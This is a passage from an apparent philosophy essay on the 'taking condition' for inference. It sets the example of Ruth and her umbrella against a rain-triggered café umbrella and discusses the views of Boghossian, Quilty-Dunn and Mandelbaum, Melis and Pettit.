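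So Ruth can take her umbrella for a reason while thinking about work, without judging that the rain is a reason to take it. Arpaly and Schroeder could distinguish her from the café umbrella by how the rain affects what she does. The café umbrella opens whether or not anybody wants to stay dry, but Ruth takes hers because she believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. If she were on her way to swim in a lake, she might leave it behind, and if it were broken, she might put on a hat.

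The argument about deliberation does not rule out recognition altogether. People recognise faces without deliberating, and perhaps Ruth recognises the rain as a reason just as quickly. But this recognition would have to move her without her deciding to apply it. If it can, a critic will ask why her belief that it is raining and her wish to stay dry could not move her on their own.

Other philosophers think that the right kind of automatic process already amounts to taking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, hold that the core of inference is a transition between sentence-like mental representations, guided by rules built into the mind. They argue that such transitions are enough for an implicit form of taking. This account excludes the café umbrella, because its sensor does not provide it with premises. Ruth, by contrast, can combine her belief that it is raining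 with many others, such as her belief that the washing is on the line.

It is less clear that this requirement excludes a computer that transforms sentences by fixed rules. Boghossian denies that machines infer in the sense that interests him, because we hold people responsible for how they reason, but at most hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for what it does. He says he is stipulating that sense of inference, so his point about responsibility does not tell us what a machine would need in order to reason.

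### Feeling that a step is right

Melis looks for a kind of taking that requires no thought about reasons. He holds, partly because of experiments with animals, that a creature can respond to evidence without being able to think of it *as* evidence, which some philosophers, including Stovall in 2025, deny. In one experiment, apes watched an experimenter hide food in one of two cups but could not see which. When they then saw that one cup was empty, many immediately chose the other. Whether or not they used anything like logic, they went from what they had seen to a conclusion that it supported.

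Melis adapts an example from Errol Lord to show how to identify such unreflective taking from the outside. Sam hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. Barcelona's win is a good reason for this conclusion, since the two teams played each other that day. But Sam dislikes Real Madrid so much that she would have drawn the same conclusion from almost anything, so the support the result gave it was not why she drew it. Someone who took the result to support the conclusion would not have drawn it from just any premise, and would give it up if she learned that Barcelona had not won, unless she had other evidence.

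This test gives sensible results in the other cases. The depressive presumably goes on believing that there is suffering in the world when he is not having fun. If a man takes an umbrella whatever the weather, rain is not his reason for taking it today. Ruth takes hers because it is raining, and puts it back when she learns about the sprinkler.

Melis also tries to explain what taking is like for the subject by appealing to feelings of certainty and doubt. In one kind of experiment, subjects learn to pick one symbol for a dense pattern on a screen and another for a sparse one. They get a reward if they are right and have to wait if they are wrong. The experimenters then add a third symbol, which lets subjects skip to a new pattern without reward or penalty. People and some other animals choose it selectively when the pattern is borderline. Melis thinks a feeling of uncertainty leads them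 to do so, without any thought about their own minds.

He suggests that similar feelings accompany steps in reasoning. The thinker takes a step if it feels right and hesitates if it feels doubtful. Ruth might reach for her umbrella on a grey but dry morning, feel unsure, and look at the sky again. Her feeling is not a belief that the clouds are a reason to take the umbrella, so she does not need a further belief to apply it.

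Such feelings can mislead people. Someone who knows that rain makes streets wet and sees wet streets may feel certain that it has rained, although a street cleaner could have wet them. Melis replies that this person may be looking for the best explanation rather than attempting a strict proof. He claims only that the feelings give some initial guidance, which is fairly reliable in simple cases.

An engineer could also imitate the effects of these feelings. The café umbrella might open only when its sensor gave a clear reading, and wait for another reading when the first was borderline. If the feeling matters because of its effects, the umbrella has an equivalent. If it matters because of how it feels, we need to know why that should make the difference between being caused to do something and doing it for a reason. The depressive could also feel certain when he goes from fun to suffering.

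Melis's account depends mostly on what he calls rational dispositions. He says they are rational because together they serve to keep a subject's picture of the world accurate and coherent, even if she cannot think about this goal. A Teleologist could call this their function. So on this version of the taking condition, recognising a reason may itself consist in having dispositions with a certain function.

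That is not yet an objection, since dispositions can differ as much as Ruth and the café umbrella do. But suppose a colleague tells Ruth that a little rain never hurt anyone. To consider whether the rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, she has to think of it as a reason. Boghossian quotes Pettit's remark that a robot with beliefs only about the world, and none about propositions, cannot ask whether two propositions are consistent. Ruth can ask such questions, and may decide to stop carrying an umbrella. Luke may be too young to ask whether the bicycle is good evidence of where Drew is hiding, but the bicycle is still his reason for looking behind the hedge.
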